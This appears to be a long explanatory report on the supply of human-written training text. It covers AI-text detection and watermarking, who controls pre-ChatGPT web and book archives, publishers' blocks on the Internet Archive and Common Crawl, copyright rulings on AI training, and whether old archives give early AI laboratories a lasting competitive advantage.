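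Computing power is not the obstacle to checking a whole web crawl for AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues' system ran open Pangram on about 30 pages a second. At that speed, one such system would take 16 months to check the roughly 1.2 billion pages with enough text in the August 2026 crawl, but a thousand could finish in half a day.

### Marking what machines write

AI companies could make detection easier by putting a watermark in the text their models generate. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the possible next tokens as favoured at every step, and the model picks favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can then count the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 should be favoured, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above average, which would happen by chance in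 fewer than one in ten million human texts.

A clear watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's model wrote the text, but a missing one proves very little, because the text may come from another model or someone may have paraphrased it. Short or factual passages leave little room for a watermark because there are few good alternatives for each word. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can turn the watermark off.

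Watermarking costs almost nothing per text, but a company that does it alone may lose customers who don't want their use of AI to show. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark by November 2022 but had not released it in 2024. Watermarks would mainly help developers who filter the web to remove text from the companies that use them and share their keys.

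Governments have begun to require the marking of AI-generated text. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, obliges providers to mark such text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The marking rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026. A plumber's AI-generated web page probably doesn't need a visible label, and neither does a newspaper article that an editor has checked.

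China's rules, in force since September 2025, are broader. They require visible labels on AI-generated text that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users. But the hidden labels are easily lost, because copying and pasting a paragraph doesn't copy the file's metadata.

In both places, the labels required by law can identify some AI-written text, but a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the page. The text could be AI-written and either exempt or in breach of the rules. Since so few newspapers voluntarily disclose their use of AI, there is little reason to expect high compliance from small publishers.

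### Vouching for what people write

Other methods start from the human author. With signed provenance, a publisher attaches a cryptographically signed record of where a text came from. Large technology and camera companies support the main standard, C2PA, which people use mostly for images and video. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that a person wrote the words, because a newspaper can also sign an AI-written article. The signature does let readers trace a false statement about authorship to the newspaper, which has a reputation to lose. The record also tends to get lost when someone copies text from a plain web page.

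Certificates of human authorship rely on authors to tell the truth. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and sign a licence to use the mark. The scheme is cheap and gives the Guild grounds to act against an author who lied. But the Guild does not watch anyone write, and the scheme covers only books, a tiny part of all new text.

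Recording the writing process gives stronger evidence. Grammarly, a company that makes writing software, offers a tool that logs which parts of a document someone typed, pasted or generated with AI, largely for students who want to show that their work is their own. A log with hours of false starts, deletions and reordered paragraphs is hard to explain if a chatbot wrote the text. The log is not proof, because someone with enough patience can retype an AI draft from another screen, and software can imitate typing. Writers also have to accept surveillance of their drafts, and nobody can create such a log for a text that already exists.

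None of these methods provides much training text yet. The easier ones depend on the signer's honesty, and the stronger ones require effort from every writer.

### Which kinds will be scarce

Bulk text from before ChatGPT will be scarce only relative to demand, since anyone can download Common Crawl's old files. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training sets would pass 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade if past growth continued. A developer might not find enough text to build a set that large, but if one did, the 12 to 47 trillion usable tokens from old crawls would make up at most 5 percent of it.

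Text about new events, laws and software cannot come from an old archive. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl included 0.7 billion addresses it had not crawled before. At 1,750 tokens a page and about ten crawls a year, that is about 12 trillion tokens a year. If people wrote half of it and 10 to 40 percent of that is good enough to use, the supply of new human text is between 0.6 and 2.5 trillion tokens a year. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the new addresses lead to old pages. That much text is plenty for keeping a model up to date but would add little to the size of a training set.

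A developer can raise the human-written share of this fresh text by using only publishers with strict editing, but that leaves much less text. If a thousand newspapers each published 150 articles of 1,000 words a day, they would produce about 73 billion tokens a year, equal to 0.2 percent of Qwen3's training set.

Fresh text with proof of a human author is scarce in absolute terms, and the only dependable way to get large amounts is to pay people to write under observation. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At $300 billion, a thousand words would cost about $4, but this assumes that people type every day of the year without stopping to think. At a tenth of that speed, a thousand words would cost $43. A test set of a million words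 would cost $43,000 in wages, which any AI company could afford, while a trillion tokens for pretraining would cost about $32 billion.

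## Who controls the archives made before generative AI?

No single organisation controls the text archived before ChatGPT. Anyone can download Common Crawl's old crawls, which hold more web text than any other archive open to bulk copying. Companies control access to much of the best-edited writing, including newspaper back issues, academic journals and most scanned books. American judges have disagreed about whether a developer that has a copy of a text may train on it.

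### Open web archives

Common Crawl is the easiest large archive to train on. Its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* reports a collection of more than 300 billion pages, and its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.2 billion in the latest crawl. The total counts a page again each time the crawler saves it. If the crawls made before ChatGPT were of average size, they contain roughly 230 billion of these saved copies.

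Some of Common Crawl's copies are incomplete because, until March 2025, its crawler cut off anything longer than about a million characters, according to an erratum on Skrenta's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). Common Crawl also doesn't own the pages, so being able to download them for free doesn't mean the people who wrote them have given permission.

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is larger and older than Common Crawl. It has been saving pages since 1996 and had more than 700 billion of its trillion pages by 2022. The Archive limits bulk downloading. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, that its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. So an AI company can't simply copy the collection as it can with Common Crawl.

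### Search engines and social platforms

Google has the largest private crawl, with an index that Epoch AI estimates at 250 billion pages. A search engine mainly needs the current version of each page, and outsiders don't know how many old versions Google has kept. Google has also scanned more than 40 million books, mostly from university libraries. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could scan books without permission to make them searchable and show short extracts, but the case was not about training language models.

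Smaller search companies can also supply training text. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, *The New York Times* and several regional newspapers accuse Brave, which runs a browser and search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI developers.

Social platforms usually don't own their users' posts. Their terms of service give them a licence to use the posts, and they control the servers, so they can decide who gets a bulk copy:

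- **Reddit** has posts going back to 2005 and has licensed them to Google and OpenAI. Unofficial copies of most posts up to early 2023 still circulate, because an independent project called Pushshift collected them while Reddit allowed it.
- **Stack Overflow** has about 24 million programming questions, which users published under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may reuse them with credit, if they share adaptations on the same terms. The company used to post full copies on the Internet Archive. Since 2024 it has offered them on its own site and asked people who download them not to train language models on them.
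- **X** has posts going back to 2006 and has belonged to the same company as the Grok chatbot since 2025. That year it changed its developer terms to forbid others from training large models on its posts. The Library of Congress also received the public posts up to the end of 2017, but had not opened them to researchers by then.
- **Meta** trains its models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It told an Australian Senate inquiry in 2024 that this material went back to 2007.

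### Publishers and libraries

News and academic publishers hold much of the text that an editor or reviewer checked before publication. Subscribers can read it, but using it in bulk for training normally requires a licence. Some publishers now negotiate as a group. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that more than 40 organisations joined a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news.

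A publisher may not have the rights to everything in its archive. In 2001 the US Supreme Court ruled that newspapers could not put freelancers' articles in electronic databases without permission. Contracts changed after that, but older articles may still belong to their authors.

National libraries collect websites under legal deposit laws, which entitle them to a copy of whatever their country publishes. The British Library and the National Library of France may show most of these pages only in their reading rooms. HathiTrust, a partnership of mostly American research libraries, has about 18 million digitised volumes, many of them copies of Google's scans. Researchers can run statistical analyses on the books still in copyright but can't download the text.

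Older books are much easier to share. In the United States, anything published before 1931 is now out of copyright. In 2025 Harvard released Institutional Books, a set of 983,004 public-domain volumes from its library that Google had scanned. They contain 242 billion tokens, about 0.7 percent as many as Qwen3's training set. Users must accept Harvard's terms to download them. The Library of Congress offers more than 20 million pages of historical American newspapers for free.

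The Common Pile, also released in 2025, is an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. But it includes text written after ChatGPT's release, so a developer who wanted only older writing would have to filter it by date.

### Pirated collections and the laboratories' own copies

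Shadow libraries are websites that distribute copyrighted books and papers without permission. One of the largest, Anna's Archive, has more than 140 million texts, according to *Publishers Charge Anna's Archive with Copyright Infringement* (Milliot, 2026). Thirteen publishers sued the site, which had offered AI developers high-speed access in return for cryptocurrency. Currier (2026) links to a report that the court ruled against the site in May 2026. Such rulings have a limited effect on a site with anonymous operators and many copies.

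AI laboratories also keep what they downloaded in earlier years, though the leading ones rarely publish an inventory. According to Press Gazette, the *Times* said in its lawsuit that Common Crawl made up 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it must have copied that data well before publishers began to block AI crawlers. Court records show that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought and scanned millions of printed ones.

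| Holder | Contents | Who can use them | Terms for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | More than 300 billion saved pages | Anyone, in bulk | Free, but copyright stays with the owners |
| Internet Archive | More than a trillion saved pages | Anyone, page by page | Scholarship and research only |
| Google | About 250 billion indexed pages, more than 40 million books | Google | Depends on copyright and publishers' opt-outs |
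| Reddit | Posts since 2005 | Readers and licensees | Paid licence |
| Stack Overflow | About 24 million questions, with answers | Anyone | Open licence, but the company objects to training |
| X and Meta | Posts since 2006 and 2007 | Mainly the owners' AI teams | Closed to most competitors |
| News and academic publishers | Back issues and journals | Subscribers and licensees | Licence, or a claim of fair use |
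| Legal deposit libraries | National web archives | Mostly visitors to reading rooms | Rarely available |
| Harvard's Institutional Books | 983,004 books | Anyone who accepts the terms | Out of copyright |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes from 30 sources | Anyone | Open licence or out of copyright |
| Anna's Archive | More than 140 million texts | Anyone with an internet connection | No permission from copyright owners |
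| AI laboratories | Mostly undisclosed | The laboratory itself | Depends on how it got each copy |

### The dispute over the Wayback Machine

Since 2025, hundreds of websites have restricted the Internet Archive because their owners fear that AI companies will use it to get around blocks on the original sites. In August 2025 Reddit limited the Wayback Machine to its homepage, so the Archive could no longer save posts, comments or profiles. Reddit said it knew of AI companies that had scraped its content through the Wayback Machine. Reddit also sells access to the same content, and Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* gives those sales as the motive for the restriction.

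USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States, added the Archive's crawler to its sites' robots.txt files during 2025. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that the owner wants crawlers to avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. *The New York Times* used stronger technical measures, which it calls "hard blocking", and also added the crawler to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025.

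Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported in January 2026 that 241 of the 1,167 news sites it checked disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive in their robots.txt files. The 241 sites were in nine countries, and USA Today Co. owned 87 percent of them, so the figure mostly reflected one company's decision.

By May, Deck and Tameez had found 382 such sites, 342 of them local. Other large American chains had joined, including McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. But part of the increase came from a wider search. The reporters had added the crawler Heritrix and its variants to their list and checked by hand some sites that were not in the original sample.

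Some of the blocks may have no effect. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that block a crawler called ia_archiverbot, but Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use it. Graham also says that one crawler name on Nieman Lab's list isn't the Archive's. Nieman Lab kept it on the list because publishers block it, believing it is the Archive's.

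**The publishers' reasons.** A newspaper can tell AI crawlers to stay off its own site, but those instructions don't apply to copies at archive.org. A *Times* spokesperson said the Wayback Machine "provides unfettered access to Times content" to AI companies and others. Robert Hahn, who runs business affairs at *The Guardian*, was more concerned about the Archive's programming interfaces, which let software request records automatically. He considered the Wayback Machine less risky because its data is less well structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

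Other publishers had different reasons. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) reports that *The Baltimore Banner* worried that chatbots would cite the archived copy instead of the newspaper. The *Financial Times* blocks every bot that tries to copy its paywalled articles, whoever runs it.

There is little public evidence that AI companies have taken news articles from the Wayback Machine. No publisher confirmed a case to Nieman Lab, and *The Guardian* described its restrictions as a precaution. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, a *Times* spokesperson says AI companies are using *Times* articles from the Archive but gives no example.

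The same article mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found Internet Archive data in AI training sets. The *Post* had examined C4, a cleaned-up version of one Common Crawl snapshot, so that text came through Common Crawl rather than from mass downloading at the Archive. In May 2023, tens of thousands of automated requests per second for the Archive's public-domain texts briefly knocked its website offline. This is stronger evidence of the risk because it shows that somebody was willing to extract text from the Archive on a large scale, although they were trying to copy old books rather than news.

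In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns understandable but unfounded. The Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new scraping methods. It also works with the internet company Cloudflare to watch for bots. Stricter limits may also inconvenience ordinary readers. One Techdirt commenter complained of being temporarily blocked after viewing two articles.

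More than 200 journalists signed a statement supporting the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Reporters use it to find articles from newspapers that have closed, and to check whether a publisher or government agency has changed a page. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a local newsletter in New York State, said his work would be "incredibly difficult" without it. *Blocking the Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026), by the digital rights group EFF, reports that Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles saved in the Archive. EFF argues that publishers should settle their dispute with AI companies in court and leave the Archive alone.

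J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site *Stat*, said the trend of publishers blocking the Internet Archive "absolutely sucks" but was "also rational", Nieman Lab reported. Another Techdirt commenter suggested a compromise in which publishers would give the Archive a private feed of articles that it would keep closed for an agreed period. This would preserve the record without giving AI companies a new source. In April 2026 the Archive was reportedly negotiating to regain access (Lozo, 2026, *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*).

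### Blocking new captures and removing old ones

Blocking the Archive's crawler does not affect pages it saved in 2015. The pre-2022 record shrinks only if someone deletes old copies or closes access to them. A block can stop the Archive from saving an old article for the first time, but a first capture in 2026 would come too late to prove that the article predates ChatGPT.

News reports often call all these measures "blocking", although they work differently:

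| Measure | New captures | Old captures |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* blocks the crawler | Stopped | No reported change |
| Reddit limits the crawler to its homepage | Stopped for posts and comments | No reported change |
| *The Guardian* filters its articles | Continue | Hidden from the Archive's programming interfaces and page search |
| The Archive excludes the *Des Moines Register* | The newspaper asks the crawler to stay away | Hidden from the public |
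| Common Crawl accepts a removal request | Stopped | Hidden from its search tools, but still in the files |

Anyone who looks up the *Des Moines Register* in the Wayback Machine gets a message that the address "has been excluded". Readers can't tell from the message whether the Archive deleted the saved pages or only hid them. The Archive could restore access to hidden pages later, but until then outside researchers can't use them.

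Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from *The New York Times* and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that both sets were still available. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied that it had lied to publishers and said it cannot edit its archive files "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools.

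This method does little to keep the articles from AI developers, who can download an entire old crawl with the articles still in it. The removals Skrenta describes obstruct historians and fact-checkers more, because the search tool they rely on to find a single page will show that Common Crawl has no copy.

Publishers have since demanded full deletion. In April 2026, 20 of them, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of Common Crawl, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June, the trade group Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal letter telling it to stop copying the group's members' protected articles and remove those already in the archive. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) notes that Common Crawl's public opt-out list already included more than 900 news sites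 under a single entry. According to Press Gazette, the group accuses Common Crawl in the letter of confirming some removals and then, after long delays, citing cost as a reason for not making them.

Publishers allege that Common Crawl copies articles meant for subscribers, while Skrenta says it never goes behind a paywall. Both can be partly right, because some websites send the full article to every visitor and then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it can save the whole text without logging in or bypassing a block.

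### Lawful access and lawful training in the United States

A developer needs a lawful way to get a text and a lawful basis for training on it. A newspaper subscription gives lawful access, but doesn't by itself permit the subscriber to copy the whole archive into a training set. A court may find that a developer trained on books lawfully but broke the law when it downloaded them.

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Three decisions from 2025 show how much the outcome can depend on the facts:

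| Case | How the developer got the text | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Copied legal summaries through a contractor | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Bought and scanned printed books | Fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Downloaded pirated books for a permanent library | Not fair use |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Downloaded pirated books for training | Fair use, on the evidence these authors presented |

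Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a search tool. The tool competed directly with Westlaw and did not generate text, so the decision may not apply to a chatbot.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training language models on books was fair use because it served a very different purpose from reading them. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, since each scan replaced the paper copy. But he found that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded to keep as a general library, whether or not it trained on them.

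Anthropic then settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works. The court gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and covers only past conduct, so it is not a licence for future training. Under the ruling, developers can also legally obtain text written before ChatGPT by buying second-hand books and scanning them. A 1995 printing, for example, is good evidence that the text is at least that old.

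Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same federal district, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. But he rejected Alsup's view of that market. He wrote that a model that can produce endless competing books could reduce sales of the originals, so training without permission would often be illegal. The ruling left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them.

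The judges also disagreed about lost licence fees. In the Ross case, Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data. Alsup and Chhabria did not, because an author is entitled to a fee for training only if the law requires permission. This question becomes more important as publishers sell more licences. These are all district court decisions, which other judges may follow or reject.

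Many more cases are pending. By May 2026, copyright owners had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026). That month, Elsevier and four other publishers sued Meta. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects the case to influence how courts treat evidence of harm to licensing. Cengage and Hachette have asked to join an older case over Google's training of Gemini, according to NISO's *Cengage and Hachette File Motion to Join Class-Action Lawsuit Against Google* (2026). In its *Complaint* (2026), Richner Communications accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of taking hundreds of thousands of articles from the owners of nearly 400 local newspapers.

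*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and the case, the most closely watched in news, was still under way in September 2026. Newly unsealed documents may help the publishers show the market harm that was not shown in the Meta case. In one, the head of ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Microsoft found readers clicked through to the *Times* and *Daily News* sites 83 to 93 percent less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches.

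This evidence is stronger for current news than for old archives. A chatbot that summarises this morning's article can replace a visit to the newspaper's website, but few people would have visited that site for a council report from 2006. The click figures also measure the effect of showing answers to readers, not the effect of training. A publisher with an old archive would probably have to rely more on lost licence fees, the kind of harm the judges disagree about.

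Contracts can restrict use further. A website's terms may forbid bulk downloading even when the text is out of copyright, so a developer could break those terms without infringing copyright.

### The European text-mining exception

A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), including commercially, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For text on the public web, the opt-out must be machine-readable, such as an instruction in a robots.txt file. Research organisations and libraries have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of.

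Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Courts are still deciding how much of AI training the exception covers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, finding that the exception did not cover the copies stored in the models.

The opt-out is harder to apply to old archives. Most newspapers had no instructions for AI crawlers in 2021, though many do now. A company that copied a site in 2021 can argue that it only had to obey the instructions in force then. A competitor that downloads the same pages from an archive today makes a new copy, so the publisher can argue that the current opt-out applies.

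A German case gives the company with the older copy some support. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, a nonprofit that had copied a photograph in 2021 while building a list of images for AI training. The photo agency's terms prohibited automated use, but they were written in ordinary prose. The court found no proof that software in 2021 could reliably interpret such terms, so it held that the opt-out was not machine-readable.

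### How old archives could disappear

The Internet Archive is vulnerable because one nonprofit runs it and much of its collection has no public copy elsewhere. In October 2024 hackers stole information on 31 million user accounts, and a flood of traffic forced the website offline. The Wayback Machine returned within days but at first could not save new pages. The Archive said its stored collections were safe. An attack on the British Library a year earlier closed access to the UK Web Archive for more than a year.

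Lawsuits also threaten the Archive. In 2024 it lost a case to book publishers over its lending of scanned books, and it removed more than 500,000 titles from lending. Record companies sued it for hundreds of millions of dollars over digitised old recordings, and the parties settled in 2025. Neither case concerned the Wayback Machine, but a large enough award could have bankrupted the Archive, which runs it.

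Some copies exist elsewhere. The Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt has a copy of the Wayback Machine's early years, and national libraries have their own captures of many sites. But coverage is uneven. The Internet Archive, citing an analysis by its data scientist Sawood Alam, reports that the Wayback Machine had saved only about 15 percent of the pages that Pew had found missing from the live web.

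All of those missing pages were in Common Crawl, because Pew drew its sample from it. An archive that developers use mainly for training may therefore hold the only copy of a page that a historian needs. Common Crawl's files are easier to duplicate than the Wayback Machine's, and many companies and universities have copied parts of them. Training sets such as FineWeb preserve some of the text, but they leave out the original page code and the pages their filters rejected.

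If Common Crawl deleted publishers' articles from its old files, companies that had already downloaded the full crawls would still have the articles, unless a court ordered them to delete their copies. A newcomer would have to license the articles or do without them.

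## Do old archives give some AI laboratories a lasting advantage?

Old web text gives AI laboratories little lasting advantage, because a newcomer can download most of the same pages from Common Crawl. Some companies hold large private collections from before ChatGPT, and Google's scanned books may be the most valuable. But companies founded in 2023 have built models only months behind the best ones. Competitors would probably find it harder to match the messages people type into a popular chatbot every day than anything written before 2022.

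### The first-mover argument

Shumailov and colleagues, whose experiments set off most of the warnings about model collapse, wrote in 2024 that their results suggest a "first mover advantage" in training language models. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, develop the same idea into a case for new laws. They are eight researchers in AI, mathematics and law, writing in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The right in their title would give newcomers access to human-made data on fair terms. Their argument depends on four claims:

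- New web text contains more and more AI-written text.
- Training on that text makes models worse.
- Nothing can replace clean text from before 2022.
- Early entrants hold the clean text, and later ones cannot get it.

There is strong evidence that AI has written or edited between a third and a half of newly published web pages.

The claim about harm is much weaker. Burden and colleagues give the example of a population in which 1 percent of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue ones. A random sample of 20 people has an 82 percent chance of containing no red hat. A model trained on that sample would show everyone in blue hats, and its output would make red hats rarer in the next sample. But this depends on the sample being tiny. With 2,000 people, the chance of missing every red hat is about one in 500 million. Training sets contain trillions of tokens, so the danger is mainly to facts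 that appear only a few times. In Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment, models deteriorated only slightly when 10 percent of the original text stayed in the training set. Burden and colleagues concede that nobody knows how badly AI-written text will affect future models, and argue for acting early as a precaution.

The amount of text written before generative AI is fixed, but a developer who wants human writing can also filter newer pages. Filtering the August 2026 crawl with open Pangram would leave a set that is about 92 percent human-written. Burden and colleagues themselves suggest that text from 2024 may be clean enough to train on, which would extend the supply by two years and help companies that started after ChatGPT.

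Latecomers can still get the old text, so the claim that they cannot is the weakest part of the case for a lasting advantage. Common Crawl's files from before ChatGPT hold an estimated 12 to 47 trillion usable tokens, and anyone can download them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, reported removing duplicates across 91 Common Crawl crawls for its first language model, and nearly all of those crawls predate ChatGPT. If every developer can get the clean text, AI-written pages harm all of them equally, however bad the harm turns out to be.

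### Where an early start does help

The argument is stronger for text that never reached the open web. Burden and colleagues point to companies that ran email, messaging, file storage and grammar-checking services before 2022. But a company that holds such text may not be free to train on it. Google says it does not train its Gemini models on the contents of Gmail, and a company that broke such a promise would risk losing users. European data protection law also requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data.

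Google's book scans are a clearer case. A typical modern book of 90,000 words has about 120,000 tokens, and the average volume in Harvard's public-domain set has 246,000. At those lengths, Google's 40 million books hold 5 to 10 trillion tokens, more than the pre-ChatGPT English text left in FineWeb after deduplication across crawls. The amount of distinct text is lower because the scans include many editions of the same works. No court has settled whether Google may train on the books still in copyright.

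A competitor could build a similar collection by buying and scanning second-hand books, as Anthropic has done with millions. If each book cost $10 to buy and scan, 40 million would cost $400 million. A leading laboratory could afford that, but a start-up could not. Many books in university libraries are also never for sale.

Some companies also copied websites before the owners blocked crawlers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied the sites in C4, a public training set from 2019, and found that in the year to 2024, site owners fully restricted about 5 percent of its tokens. Among the most actively maintained and important sources, the share was at least 28 percent. But C4 is still available, so the restrictions mostly keep newcomers from collecting later versions of those pages.

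Google has better access to those later versions than anyone else. Few site owners block its main crawler, because doing so removes their sites from Google Search. Google offers a separate setting that keeps pages out of Gemini's training data. But at a 2025 court hearing, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified that the company's search division could still train its own AI products on those pages. According to a document from the hearing, publishers' opt-outs had removed half of the 160 billion tokens in one dataset. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, has reported that Google's crawler reaches far more distinct pages than those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Paid agreements can widen the gap. In 2024 Reddit shut out search engines that had no agreement with it, and for a time Google was the only major one showing new Reddit posts.

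This advantage may last, but it comes from new pages, so it would exist even if no archive from before 2022 had survived.

### What the search-data orders give competitors

Courts and regulators have already tried to reduce Google's lead in search data. In 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to share data with approved competitors at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying it. For every page in its search index, Google must provide:

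- an identifying number and the web address
- a note of which pages are duplicates
- the times when Google first saw the address and last crawled it
- a spam score and a flag for the type of device

The list does not include the text of the pages, but the times could help a competitor assemble an old archive. If Google first saw an address in 2016, an old copy of the page probably exists, and the competitor could look for it in Common Crawl. It would need the old copy because the owner may have rewritten the page since. The licence also lets competitors use the data only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product, and it is unclear whether building a training set would qualify.

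Google must also share, at least twice, the records of user behaviour used in two of its ranking systems. These records show which results people clicked, so they are more useful for ranking pages than for teaching a model to write.

To qualify for access, a competitor must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security. In May, the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) gave late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 as the earliest likely date for access. A technical committee has to write the rules first. In August, the US Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) was still dealing with whether courts could make the committee's staff testify and where those staff could work afterwards.

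Both sides have appealed, and the appeal could change the order or end it. They asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In January Google asked Mehta to postpone the sharing, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once competitors had them, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May because sharing was still months away. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a postponement.

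The European Union has gone further on search records. Under binding rules from July 2026, Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines and AI chatbots that have a search function (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Competitors would get daily records for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Licensing is due to start in January 2027, but Google has challenged the order in court and asked for its suspension. Its objections include weak safeguards and a lack of users' consent (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

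These orders could make it easier to compete with Google in search, but neither would supply the old pages themselves.

### How newcomers caught up

Companies founded after ChatGPT's release are not falling further behind, as they should be if exclusive archives were essential. Moonshot and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

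*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

The companies also differ in computing power, staff and methods, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of old text. If newcomers had no advantages of their own, the leaders' combined advantages, including their archives, would amount to less than a year of progress.

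Newcomers can save time by training their own models to imitate the answers of another company's stronger model, a practice called distillation. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) mentions an early example, Alpaca. Its makers at Stanford trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples, which they generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

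At 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of FineWeb. Distillation therefore cannot replace the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but it can teach a pretrained model to reason, write code or use tools. It also counts against the first-mover argument, because these companies went to considerable trouble to get AI-written text.

Other barriers to competition look more durable than old text. Vipra and Korinek describe a market where training a model is very expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, which favours a few large companies. They list computing power, talent and data among the scarce resources. A company can also partly make up for missing text by spending more on chips.

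User data may be the most durable advantage. An established company can ask millions of people which of two answers they prefer. A newcomer needs users to get this feedback but needs a competitive model to attract users, a problem that Burden and colleagues call a lock-out. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes a similar area that closed laboratories could dominate, possibly by training directly on user feedback.

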